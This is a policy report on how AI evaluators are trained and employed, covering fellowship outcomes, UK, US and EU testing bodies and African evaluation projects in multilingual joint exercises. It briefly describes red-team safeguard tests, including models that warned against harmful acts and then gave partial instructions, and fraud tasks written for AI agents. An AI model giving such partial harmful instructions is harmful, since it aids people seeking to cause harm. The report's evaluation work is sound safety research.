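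Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at 647 profiles from nine fellowships and also found that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. A third of the profiles came from MATS, so the agreement with MATS is weaker support than it seems. Clay covered only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. He produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high.

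Some people in the sample may also have had no lasting job. Of the 647, 72 had taken another fellowship afterwards, including 20% of those from ERA, one of the nine programmes. One reader replied that taking a second fellowship was reasonable, because some people need six months to change careers and others need three. This is a fair defence of the fellowships, but the people on a second stipend still had no employer.

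| Outcome | MATS, finished before 2025 | Clay's nine fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Working in AI safety | 80% | About 80% |
| At a leading AI company, outside its safety teams | Not separated | About 4.5% |
| In government | Not separated | Not separated |
| In their home country | Not separated | Not separated |

Clay's estimate of 4.5%, or about 30 people, excludes alumni on the companies' safety teams, so the share working for these companies in any role must be higher. A common worry among AI safety funders is that fellowships train people who then make AI more powerful, but the estimate suggests that few alumni do. A donor trying to build a public institution has a different worry, that alumni will join these companies in any role, because those on safety teams are just as unavailable to a ministry as those who build products.

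Job labels are also hard to interpret. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni who had finished before the winter of 2023–24 described themselves as working on AI capabilities, but it would be harsh to count all three as having left AI safety. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, and one of them also did safety research. The third worked at an incubator on startups meant to improve AI safety.

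GovAI, a research centre that trains people in AI governance, lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni have gone in its annual report for 2025. The list is evidence that some fellows reach a government testing body, but GovAI presents these destinations as examples, so they don't show how common that is.

### Courses in Africa and the jobs that follow

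The nine programmes in Clay's study do not include BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online, or programmes aimed at lower-income regions, such as ILINA in Kenya, AI Safety South Africa and AI Safety Asia. Better data on the nine programmes would therefore still leave out many of the people who matter most to countries without a testing body.

The Global Center on AI Governance works in those regions. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes certificate courses at three South African universities and a free online course with more than 1,000 registrants. The centre also paid for five African women to attend the course at the University of Cape Town. The report's highlights for the year include more than 45 publications and 70 speaking engagements, but not how many students found relevant work or where.

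The certificate courses cover AI governance and ethics, not testing. The centre's newest project, which is closer to this report's subject, is an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security that it is setting up with the University of Cape Town.

Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's foreign ministry pay for the hub through a multi-year grant. They also fund the centre's two main projects. If nobody else takes over the salaries, jobs at the hub will last only as long as the grant.

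The centre has a team of 13. If a fifth of them left each year and graduates of its courses filled every vacancy, two or three graduates a year would get jobs there. Charities of this size can train far more people than they can employ, so most of the jobs would have to come from governments, universities or companies.

Governments in the region have so far produced more AI plans than jobs for evaluators. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. A Nigerian bill could create more jobs than these plans because it would require companies and others to assess the risks of AI systems. But Okolo and Raji found the bill lacking in technical requirements, so organisations might be able to comply by filling in a form.

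The Global Center also runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. Its members already work on policy, so they could use training without first having to find a job, and they are the officials who could create posts for testers. The network's meetings don't provide training in AI evaluation, but a donor would have a better chance of strengthening institutions by funding a longer programme for this group than by funding another open online course.

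### Pay and departures in London

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that a government can attract AI evaluators despite paying less than companies do. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI itself reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

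Institute staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. Many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year for £145,000 would take a pay cut of about 90%.

In a recruitment advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the top package is £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 technical allowance. The allowance is outside the usual pay framework for government technology jobs, and without it the institute could offer less than half as much. A health ministry that wants to copy the institute should therefore ask its finance ministry for a similar exception before it sends anyone on a course.

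Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. The institute then has to keep replacing people, like the US military in Becker's account, but it did not pay to train the many recruits who learned their skills at OpenAI, Google or a university. One team leader, Xander Davies, is an American who joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

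The institute's success therefore shows that money, an attractive mission and early access to unreleased models can attract people who are already trained, but it provides little evidence on whether training can build a testing body. A ministry in a country with no large AI company has far fewer such people nearby and would have trouble persuading foreigners to come for a local salary.

Several of the institute's senior people changed jobs in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit there. He called the institute his favourite job so far and planned to remain an adviser, so higher pay might not have kept him.

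In August the UK AI Security Institute got a new director, Henry de Zoete, who had helped to create it. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had closed the science department that ran the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Kahn, 2026, *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*). In September Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*).

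Psychological strain may be another reason to leave. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026) cites a September Financial Times report that several employees had gone on leave because of psychological difficulties. Testers who spend their days trying to get weapons instructions out of chatbots may need support that an ordinary ministry wouldn't normally budget for.

Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute who now works for an American non-profit, described other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He said that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff, anonymised hiring can miss people with rare skills, and slow security clearance keeps out experts who haven't lived in Britain for long. The institute has tried a faster hiring procedure that still includes interviews and outside oversight.

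The clearance rule also matters to other countries. The job advertised on IT Jobs Watch required clearance that depends on at least two years of UK residence, so a fellow coming straight from Nairobi would not have been eligible. The institute is one of the few places where an official could learn how a government runs these tests, but some of its jobs are closed to the officials who would benefit most.

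None of this evidence gives the institute's exit rate. Under the earlier staffing model, an institute of 100 people needs ten recruits a year if it loses a tenth of its staff, and 25 if it loses a quarter. Its headcount would be the same either way, but it would spend far more time teaching newcomers in the second case. The institute has at least continued under three prime ministers and through a change of name and the closure of its department, which is better evidence of institutional capacity than a list of famous employees.

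### Washington and Brussels

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times. The UK institute's budget is almost nine times as large.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency, NIST, took over temporarily. This was the second change of leadership in three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

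CyberScoop (2026) reported that NIST had lost more than 700 jobs since the start of 2025, including 89 at a laboratory that checks the government's encryption. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs in February 2025. A new institute is especially vulnerable to such cuts because most of its staff are recent hires. Lawfare linked the institute's reduced capacity to politics, since the Biden administration had created it to serve an approach to AI that the next administration did not share.

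Becker's theory doesn't cover these losses, because the government cut the jobs and better training would not have prevented that. A donor helping a new testing body should look at how easily the next government could close it, and whether a law or a separate budget protects it.

The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units enforcing the EU's AI law and examining the most advanced models together had 71 staff in August 2026, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. Filling all of these posts would enlarge the two units by more than half.

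The EU AI Office has been slow to hire senior people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in the office's early period that it had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser job had closed months before. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. One of its early specialists came from the UK institute and another from Google. Hiring from another government's testing body strengthens one institution at the other's expense without increasing the total number of specialists.

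The office's contracts also limit how long staff can stay. In a July recruitment notice, the European Commission (2026) offered one-year contracts that could be extended to a maximum of six years in total. If 60 people worked on these terms and all stayed the full six years, the office would have to replace an average of ten a year. If a tenth also resigned each year, it would need about 13 replacements a year.

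A six-year limit need not damage a large office, provided it keeps recruiting and experienced staff overlap with new ones. The limit would be riskier for a ministry whose three testers all started together, because their contracts could end in the same year. The ministry could reduce that risk at no cost by staggering their start dates.

Most countries could not afford an employer like any of these three. According to Kahn, at least ten bodies followed the British model, including one in Kenya. Yearly figures on the Kenyan body's staff, pay and departures would help other lower-income countries more than the same figures from London or Brussels.

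### Lost to home or useful abroad

Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. The estimate is old for this field and covers elite researchers from both rich and poor countries, so it is not a reliable guide to how many Kenyan fellows will leave. Their share could be higher because the pay gap is wider, or lower because visas are harder to get.

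Higher salaries are only part of the attraction. Okolo and Raji also point to universities that lack computing power and specialist teachers, and to internet penetration of 37% in Africa, compared with 67% worldwide. Weak facilities probably also held back the Fulbright fellows who returned to poor countries. Some places are improving, and Okolo and Raji cite 2021 research that named Lagos, Johannesburg, Bangalore and São Paulo among the emerging centres for AI.

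When a fellow from a lower-income country joins a leading AI company, her home country may have lost her. Her experience and salary grow each year, so a ministry that couldn't afford her before is even less likely to afford her later. Company shares can make returning more expensive still, because officials may have to sell them to avoid a conflict of interest, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic when he became chair of the UK institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion.

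The more hopeful view is that people at these companies become useful contacts and some eventually come back. The UK institute's hiring supports this view, since Irving came from Google DeepMind and Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. People like them know how developers test their own models and whom to ask for access. India's computing industry similarly gained from programmers who returned from America.

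Former company employees can also bring the company's assumptions with them. Irving wrote that while at DeepMind he had thought most technical safety research belonged inside AI companies, but later decided this was "a bad take". He came to believe that the companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies. A ministry that relied entirely on former company staff might adopt the same strategies without noticing, and so give less attention to faults that matter mainly in its own clinics.

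An emigrant can also help without returning. In the clinic example, she could explain how to apply for deeper access to a model, or spend an evening checking the marking scheme for the Swahili questions. But she should not evaluate her own employer's chatbot, and her contract may stop her from sharing what she knows about its weaknesses.

The pessimistic view is the safer assumption for a country with no testing body, because a contact abroad is useful only if someone at home is doing work that she can help with. The UK could bring people back from AI companies because it had a well-funded institute for them to join. A donor who sends ten fellows abroad before such an institute exists is counting on the government to create one before the fellows settle elsewhere.

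Records kept for five years would show which view was right in a given country:

| What to record | Evidence of a loss | Evidence of a useful link |
|---|---|---|
| Each fellow's employer, job and country | Still abroad, with no work for anyone at home | Back home, or regularly helping a named institution |
| Who ran the ministry's latest evaluations | Nobody, or a foreign contractor | Local staff whom the fellow taught or advised |
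| The ministry's access to AI models | No better than in countries with no one at the company | Better, through an introduction the fellow made |

The ministry should keep the second and third of these records, because a fellow may overestimate how much she helped. It should also note what the help produced, because a corrected marking scheme that the ministry keeps using is much stronger evidence than a friendly call that leads to no evaluation.

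These records still wouldn't show what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. Clay calls this information the "golden egg", and several fellowship leaders have asked for it. MATS already has much of the data needed to estimate it. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 600 reached the last stage. Mentors ranked the applicants they considered, then made about 120 offers. Those just below the cutoff went on a waiting list.

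Applicants at the top of the waiting list are probably much like those who barely got a place, so MATS could reasonably estimate the fellowship's effect by following both groups for five years and comparing them. Comparing everyone who reached the last stage with everyone who just missed it would work less well, because only about one in five of those who reached it got an offer. Even if a fellowship raised a person's chance of working in AI safety by 30 percentage points, the gap between those two groups would be only about six percentage points.

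The same comparison could show whether a fellowship leads people to emigrate. If 60% of fellows from lower-income countries were living abroad five years later, but only 30% of similar people on the waiting list were, the fellowship probably caused much of the emigration. If the two shares were equal, most of the fellows who left would probably have gone anyway. MATS would have to pool several years of applicants to get a clear answer, because few applicants in any one year are likely to be both from a particular country and close to the admission cutoff.

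## Who designs and runs AI evaluations outside the leading states

A trained evaluator who joins a ministry still needs a model to test, a computer to run it on and permission to publish the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who has these things outside the leading states. It covers twelve evaluation projects in Africa and each member's role in the three published joint exercises of the international network of government testing bodies. In both, African participants often supplied languages, data and test questions while institutions elsewhere set the rules and ran the models.

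### Two kinds of authority

Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and what counts as harm. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. In the clinic example, a health ministry that writes the Swahili questions and the marking scheme has design authority. If the ministry runs the test on free credit from the company that sells the chatbot, the company holds much of the infrastructure authority because it can withdraw the credit.

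A participant can also control only part of an evaluation's design. Adan and colleagues distinguish setting the rules of an evaluation from contributing tasks or translations under someone else's rules. For example, a ministry could write fifty questions and still have no say in whether a vague answer counts as a pass.

Combining the two kinds of authority gives four possible positions:

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls it, or runs the models |
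|---|---|---|
| Others design the test | Extractive collaboration | Execution without design |
| The evaluator designs the test | Dependent innovation | Constrained independence |

Adan and colleagues describe as extractive collaboration a study that a Spanish team designed and ran using ultrasound scans from African hospitals. Their example of execution without design is the EU AI Office, which ran cybersecurity tests in the third joint exercise but has no recorded part in designing them. AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 languages, is a case of dependent innovation because Masakhane, an African community of language researchers, designed it but ran it on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, had constrained independence when it designed a speech-recognition study and ran it with grant money, because it controlled the work but could continue only if it found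 another grant.

### Twelve projects in Africa

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently classified each project, then discussed disagreements until they agreed.

| Project | African role | Source of computing power | African participants' independence |
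|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual exercise | Kenya marked and analysed Kiswahili answers | Singapore's institute | None |
| Joint exercise on AI agents | Kenya wrote tasks, translated and marked | Singapore's institute | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech medical test | No authors at African institutions | Outside Africa | Not assessed |
| Fetal ultrasound | Hospitals collected scans | Spanish team | Not assessed |
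| Uhura | Designed and translated a benchmark | Company services, with OpenAI credits | Partial |
| AfroBench | Designed a benchmark from 22 datasets | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Led translation into 17 languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| HealthBench critique | Criticised an OpenAI medical benchmark | None used | For the critique only |
| Higher-education review | Reviewed studies of AI in universities | None used | For the review only |
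| InkubaLM | Built and tested a small language model | Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Sunbird | Designed and ran a speech study | Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti | Built and tested a collection of tweets | University computers and paid cloud services | High |

Africans controlled both the design and the infrastructure of the two projects with high independence, Sunbird and SAfriSenti. Projects in which they controlled only the design had partial independence at most.

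This result follows partly from the definitions. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team that relied on someone else's computers could hardly score high. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a documented pattern in a few cases rather than a statistical finding.

The result also depends on how they classify funding. They treat a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but company credits as only partly under its control, because the company can withdraw them. This is reasonable, since the Hewlett Foundation had no say in Sunbird's design. But if they had counted grants as outside the evaluator's control, Sunbird would have moved to dependent innovation, leaving SAfriSenti as the only project with full control of both.

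Adan and colleagues describe all twelve projects as running on time-limited resources, a finding that is less sensitive to definitions. SAfriSenti's university computers seem to be a partial exception. None of the company credit schemes they checked renews automatically, so researchers have to reapply. A team can produce one excellent evaluation with time-limited resources but may then be unable to test the next model.

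### Kenya's part in the joint exercises

In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The published account names only the three institutes that led the exercise, so it is unclear what Kenya did.

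One strand of the second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering five kinds of harm, including privacy breaches and violent crime. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. It also wrote the guide for human markers and led the analysis.

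Kenya's staff marked the Kiswahili (Swahili) answers and wrote the section about them. The models sometimes warned against a harmful act and then gave partial instructions for it. Adan and colleagues report that the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points. Knowing this would help a government choose between two chatbots, and Singapore's institute needed Kiswahili speakers to find it out.

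Kenya did more in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools an agent would need to attempt them. Its staff also translated tasks, marked answers and helped analyse records from a separate strand on cybersecurity.

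Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them under its own rules. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises.

Going from marking answers to writing tasks in five months is real progress and suggests that people can learn this work by taking part in it. But the contributor lists for the second and third exercises appear to name the same four Kenyans. The exercises are therefore evidence of what those four can do, but they don't establish whether Kenya's institute could do this work without them.

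Kenya may also be closer to running its own tests than its record suggests. Singapore's institute made the multilingual prompts and measures publicly available on Moonshot, and both models in that exercise are free to download. Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili part without permission if it committed engineers and rented some computing power. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing power of its own. If the institute published a new Kiswahili test run by its own staff, that would be much better evidence of national capacity than taking part in a fourth exercise led by others.

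### The same division among richer countries

Adan and colleagues recorded what all ten members did in each of the three exercises to find out whether Kenya's role was simply the result of having less money. There are 29 records because the United States did not join the third exercise. Seven are blank because the account of the first exercise doesn't name those members, so the comparison depends on the other 22.

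| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or designed new parts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Canada's role was much like Kenya's, although Kenya contributed more to the design. Canadian staff translated and marked material in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for both languages and helped with the cybersecurity analysis, but there is no record of them running models. National income alone therefore can't explain who ran the tests.

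Canada also fits the study's definition of extractive collaboration, which suggests the term is too harsh for some of these arrangements. A country may be content to supply language experts and let Singapore run the software. Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, which don't show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. The documents may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other countries' work, so a missing record doesn't prove a country did nothing. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle some of these questions.

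Canada and Kenya probably differ more in what they could do outside the exercises. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that Canada's institute received about $36.5 million in 2025, so Canada could probably pay to run its own tests. No comparable funding is on record for Kenya.

Other members that didn't lead still ran models. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises. In the third, South Korea tried different model sizes and settings, and France tried different instructions for the automatic marker. Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya all helped design new parts of that exercise, but there is no record of Kenya running a model.

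For the second exercise, Australia drew on researchers inside and outside government, at the national science agency's Data61, a university AI institute and three other organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A smaller country could pay a local university to run the models while a few officials decide what to test. The officials would still need enough skill to judge the university's work.

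### Scoring answers in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi

In the third exercise, two language models marked each agent's work as a pass or a fail, and people then marked it too. Seah and colleagues measured how often they disagreed:

discrepancy rate = tasks on which the person and the model disagreed / tasks that the person was able to mark

Adan and colleagues report that the rate of disagreement between human and model markers ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the model. In most risk categories, it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One likely reason is that the developer of one of the two models claimed support only for English. The human markers could also see the models' marks while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the true rates could be higher.

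Adan and colleagues point out that automatic marking worked worst in the languages of people with the least control over the scoring tools. India, where many people speak Telugu and Hindi, is not a member of the network. The researchers avoid saying that this lack of control caused the errors, and results from the second exercise support that caution. Disagreement in that exercise was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%, although Japan helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests.

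Automatic marking in Swahili can also work well. The 2026 study *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* used a language model to judge whether English and Swahili answers had similar meanings, and reports 95% agreement with a native speaker. However, only one person checked the results, and comparing two short texts is easier than following an agent through a fraud. The model also missed some differences in tone, treating "they're still learning" as equivalent to the harsher "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness").

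An evaluator has to check an automatic marker separately for each language and each kind of task. This work suits a training programme because a ministry can do it with native speakers, a clear marking scheme and very little computing power.

### Whether computing power is the main barrier

SAfriSenti suggests that a modest budget can be enough to evaluate language models. Researchers at South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, and volunteers helped label the feelings expressed in them. The team then tested existing language models on the tweets, using university computers and some paid cloud services. The project had no dedicated funding, yet Adan and colleagues rated its independence as high. Its main limit was the number of volunteers. Sunbird used more powerful chips, but only for about 20 hours in total.

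The ultrasound study required even less equipment. A team in Barcelona used one consumer-grade graphics card to train a model to interpret scans of unborn babies, then tested it on 120 patients from Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. After the team adapted the model using a few local patients, it scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten people at African institutions were co-authors, but the paper credits them with collecting images and records no African role in the design or analysis.

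Adan and colleagues attribute that division of work to a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority that the African hospitals could not supply. A shortage of advanced chips can't explain it. A training programme could provide the expertise, but it is less clear that training would have changed who designed the study, because the documents don't show whether anyone offered the hospitals a larger role.

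These were small jobs, however. According to Dias, HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 language models in 42 scenarios, spent about $38,000 on access to commercial models and used an estimated 19,500 hours of processor time on open ones, nearly a thousand times as much processor time as Sunbird. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that limited computing power makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of the most advanced models.

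How much computing power matters therefore depends on the test. A shortage is unlikely to stop a health ministry from asking a clinic chatbot 200 questions, since the company runs the chatbot on its own machines, but it could easily stop the ministry from hosting a large open model or repeating a long test on thirty products. A donor should find out which of these the ministry needs to do before buying chips or deciding that it needs none.

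### A standard for independent evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with outside testing, published AEF-1 in 2025, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to be able to question a model freely and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. They should also be open about their methods.

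Eight of the twelve African projects had an African evaluator whose position Adan and colleagues could compare with AEF-1. None documented all of AEF-1's conditions, but they fell short for different reasons. In the joint exercises, Kenya used another institute's access and followed its rules. The teams behind Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench controlled their analysis but had not secured lasting access to models. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest, and were limited more by lack of money than by any company.

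These teams' failure to document every condition is not a serious fault. Adan and colleagues say that few academic evaluations anywhere would meet the standard. It is meant for outsiders who test a company's system, and it fits Sunbird poorly because Sunbird tested models it had trained itself. Some teams may also have had rights that they didn't mention in their papers.

AEF-1 is more useful as a checklist before a partnership starts. A Kenyan official could ask for written terms on how long access will last, who can publish the results and whether Kenya can reuse the tasks it wrote. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the models and lead at least one part, including the scoring. If Kenya had run and scored the fraud tasks it wrote, its staff would have practised most of the steps in an evaluation.

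### Testing the systems already in use

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that the institutes are testing the wrong things, because governments created them to study the most advanced models while the systems affecting people in poorer countries go unchecked. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published evaluations from the past ten years of systems in use across Latin America, Africa and the southern half of Asia.

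Their best example is an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers had reported a score of 0.94 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the ultrasound model. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the system missed roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. About three children in 1,000 were separated, and the system flagged the 5% of children with the highest risk scores. Out of 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000 and find about 219 of the 300 cases, so about one alert in 23 would be correct.

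The system also predicted the wrong outcome. Its developers used separation from the family as a measure of harm because it was the easiest outcome to predict, but many mistreated children never enter a protection programme. To find this flaw, the auditors needed statistics, access to government records and knowledge of how child protection works. Testing whether a new chatbot could help with a cyberattack would not have revealed it. The auditors delivered their findings in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published them.

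Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the main problem is funding rather than capacity. They expect skilled auditors to appear once someone requires audits and pays for them. They therefore recommend that development banks and foundations make independent evaluation a condition of their funding and guarantee publication in advance. Berg saw that aid-funded training often reached governments that had not asked for it. The funding condition would help with this problem, because a ministry that must produce an evaluation to receive a loan has a reason to employ an evaluator.

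Their organisation, Eticas, has done several hundred audits and assessments, so its work shows that experienced auditors can work cheaply in poorer countries, but not that local auditors would emerge if funding were available. Funders might just hire Eticas again. Eticas would also benefit from a rule requiring more audits.

Their description of the institutes is also too narrow. The joint exercises, conducted in languages including Kiswahili, covered fraud, privacy and ordinary crime, which are relevant concerns in Nairobi. But the exercises tested models in artificial settings rather than products where people use them. AISI reports that the network has started to discuss this gap and that Singapore's institute has written guidance on testing whole systems.

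### Sharing the work with other organisations

After interviewing 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America, Dias recommends a wider network of private auditors, universities, charities, and bodies that certify products or check the auditors. She doesn't expect every government to do its own testing, but governments would decide which systems need it, then support and supervise the testers.

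A widely used English test for bias doesn't cover caste, so Indian researchers rewrote or replaced its questions, checked them with local people and translated them into seven languages. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil-society group, brought together social workers, journalists and people affected by online abuse to write more than 1,000 prompts in Hindi. A ministry would struggle to employ all of these people, but it could use their questions.

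This arrangement still needs customers. One of Dias's interviewees said that in poorer countries, it is mainly companies with foreign clients that pay for such work, because of laws such as the EU's AI Act. Many national certification bodies also lack the staff and money to take on AI. Public money is scarce too. Dias puts India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million, about an eighteenth of what Canada's institute received, though the two budgets may not cover the same work.

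Galdon Clavell and Magaard likewise want outside auditors to have a larger role. Their agreement with Dias is not fully independent, because Galdon Clavell was an expert adviser on the brief. Under both accounts, government would still need to commission the tests, understand the results and act on them.

### An African institute, India's institute and a new network

Segun and colleagues propose a single AI safety institute for Africa. It would test locally developed models, study risks in the region, help national regulators and seek access to advanced computing power. They also want benchmarks for at least 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

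The proposal cites an index that found evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Kenya was the only country with evidence of government policy and government action as well as work by outside groups. The data are from 2021 to 2023, so they miss much recent activity. The index also counts policy documents, which are weak evidence that anyone can run a test.

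A shared institute makes economic sense because several countries could use the same Kiswahili questions, and few could afford their own specialists in every type of test. But a regional body would be further from the officials who buy software and might have no legal power over them. The proposal lists many tasks for the institute but sets no budget or staffing level. If the institute depended on a company's computing credits, it would, like AfroBench, have full control of its questions but no guarantee that it could run them the following year.

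Adan and Wiaterek also co-wrote this proposal, so their later finding that Africa needs permanent evaluation infrastructure is not independent support for it, although the evidence they collected on the twelve projects is new.

Having a national institute doesn't guarantee a country a place in international testing. Dias notes that India and China both have a dedicated AI safety institute or agency but are not members of the network. No Indian institution took part in the joint exercises that tested Telugu and Hindi, two of the languages in which automatic marking was least reliable in the third exercise. India's institute could supply native speakers and local examples of harm, and the network's members could share their methods with it.

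Indian organisations have also helped set up an alternative, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Futures Lab launched it in February 2026 with a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and other partners, including the Global Center on AI Governance and Brazil's ITS Rio. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the network's five initial projects, which cover multilingual benchmarks, gender-related harms, government purchasing, evaluation methods and health information systems.

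Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many poorer countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She argued that independent groups close to the people using AI could find risks that laboratory tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from maternal health. A woman in labour might describe her waters breaking in words that translate as "thrown away water", and a chatbot that took her literally could miss an emergency.

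The new network is well placed to write questions like that one, but its members are mainly research and civil-society organisations, so it faces the same difficulty as many of the African projects. Digital Watch reports that companies including Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and data sharing. That would help the network start, but it could leave companies in control of the resources needed to test their products. The purchasing project may matter most to governments, because a health ministry that writes a Swahili test into its contracts can require the seller to provide access and can refuse to buy a chatbot that fails.

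## How far evidence from other fields applies to AI testing

There are several reasons for caution in applying evidence from older fields to AI testing. One is that AI testers' training goes out of date much faster than that of Malawi's statisticians. Some differences between the fields make a lasting AI testing unit harder to build than a good laboratory or statistics office, and others make it easier.

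### How quickly the skills go out of date

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can do, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leading models can do tasks about ten times as long at the end of a one-year course as at the start (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

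The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error of that size would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. But errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for the tasks could move each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

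Particular tests go out of date fastest. METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already described the new set as "nearly saturated", meaning that few of the tasks were still hard enough to challenge the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, models take about 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top, so the test could barely distinguish a new model from one a year older.

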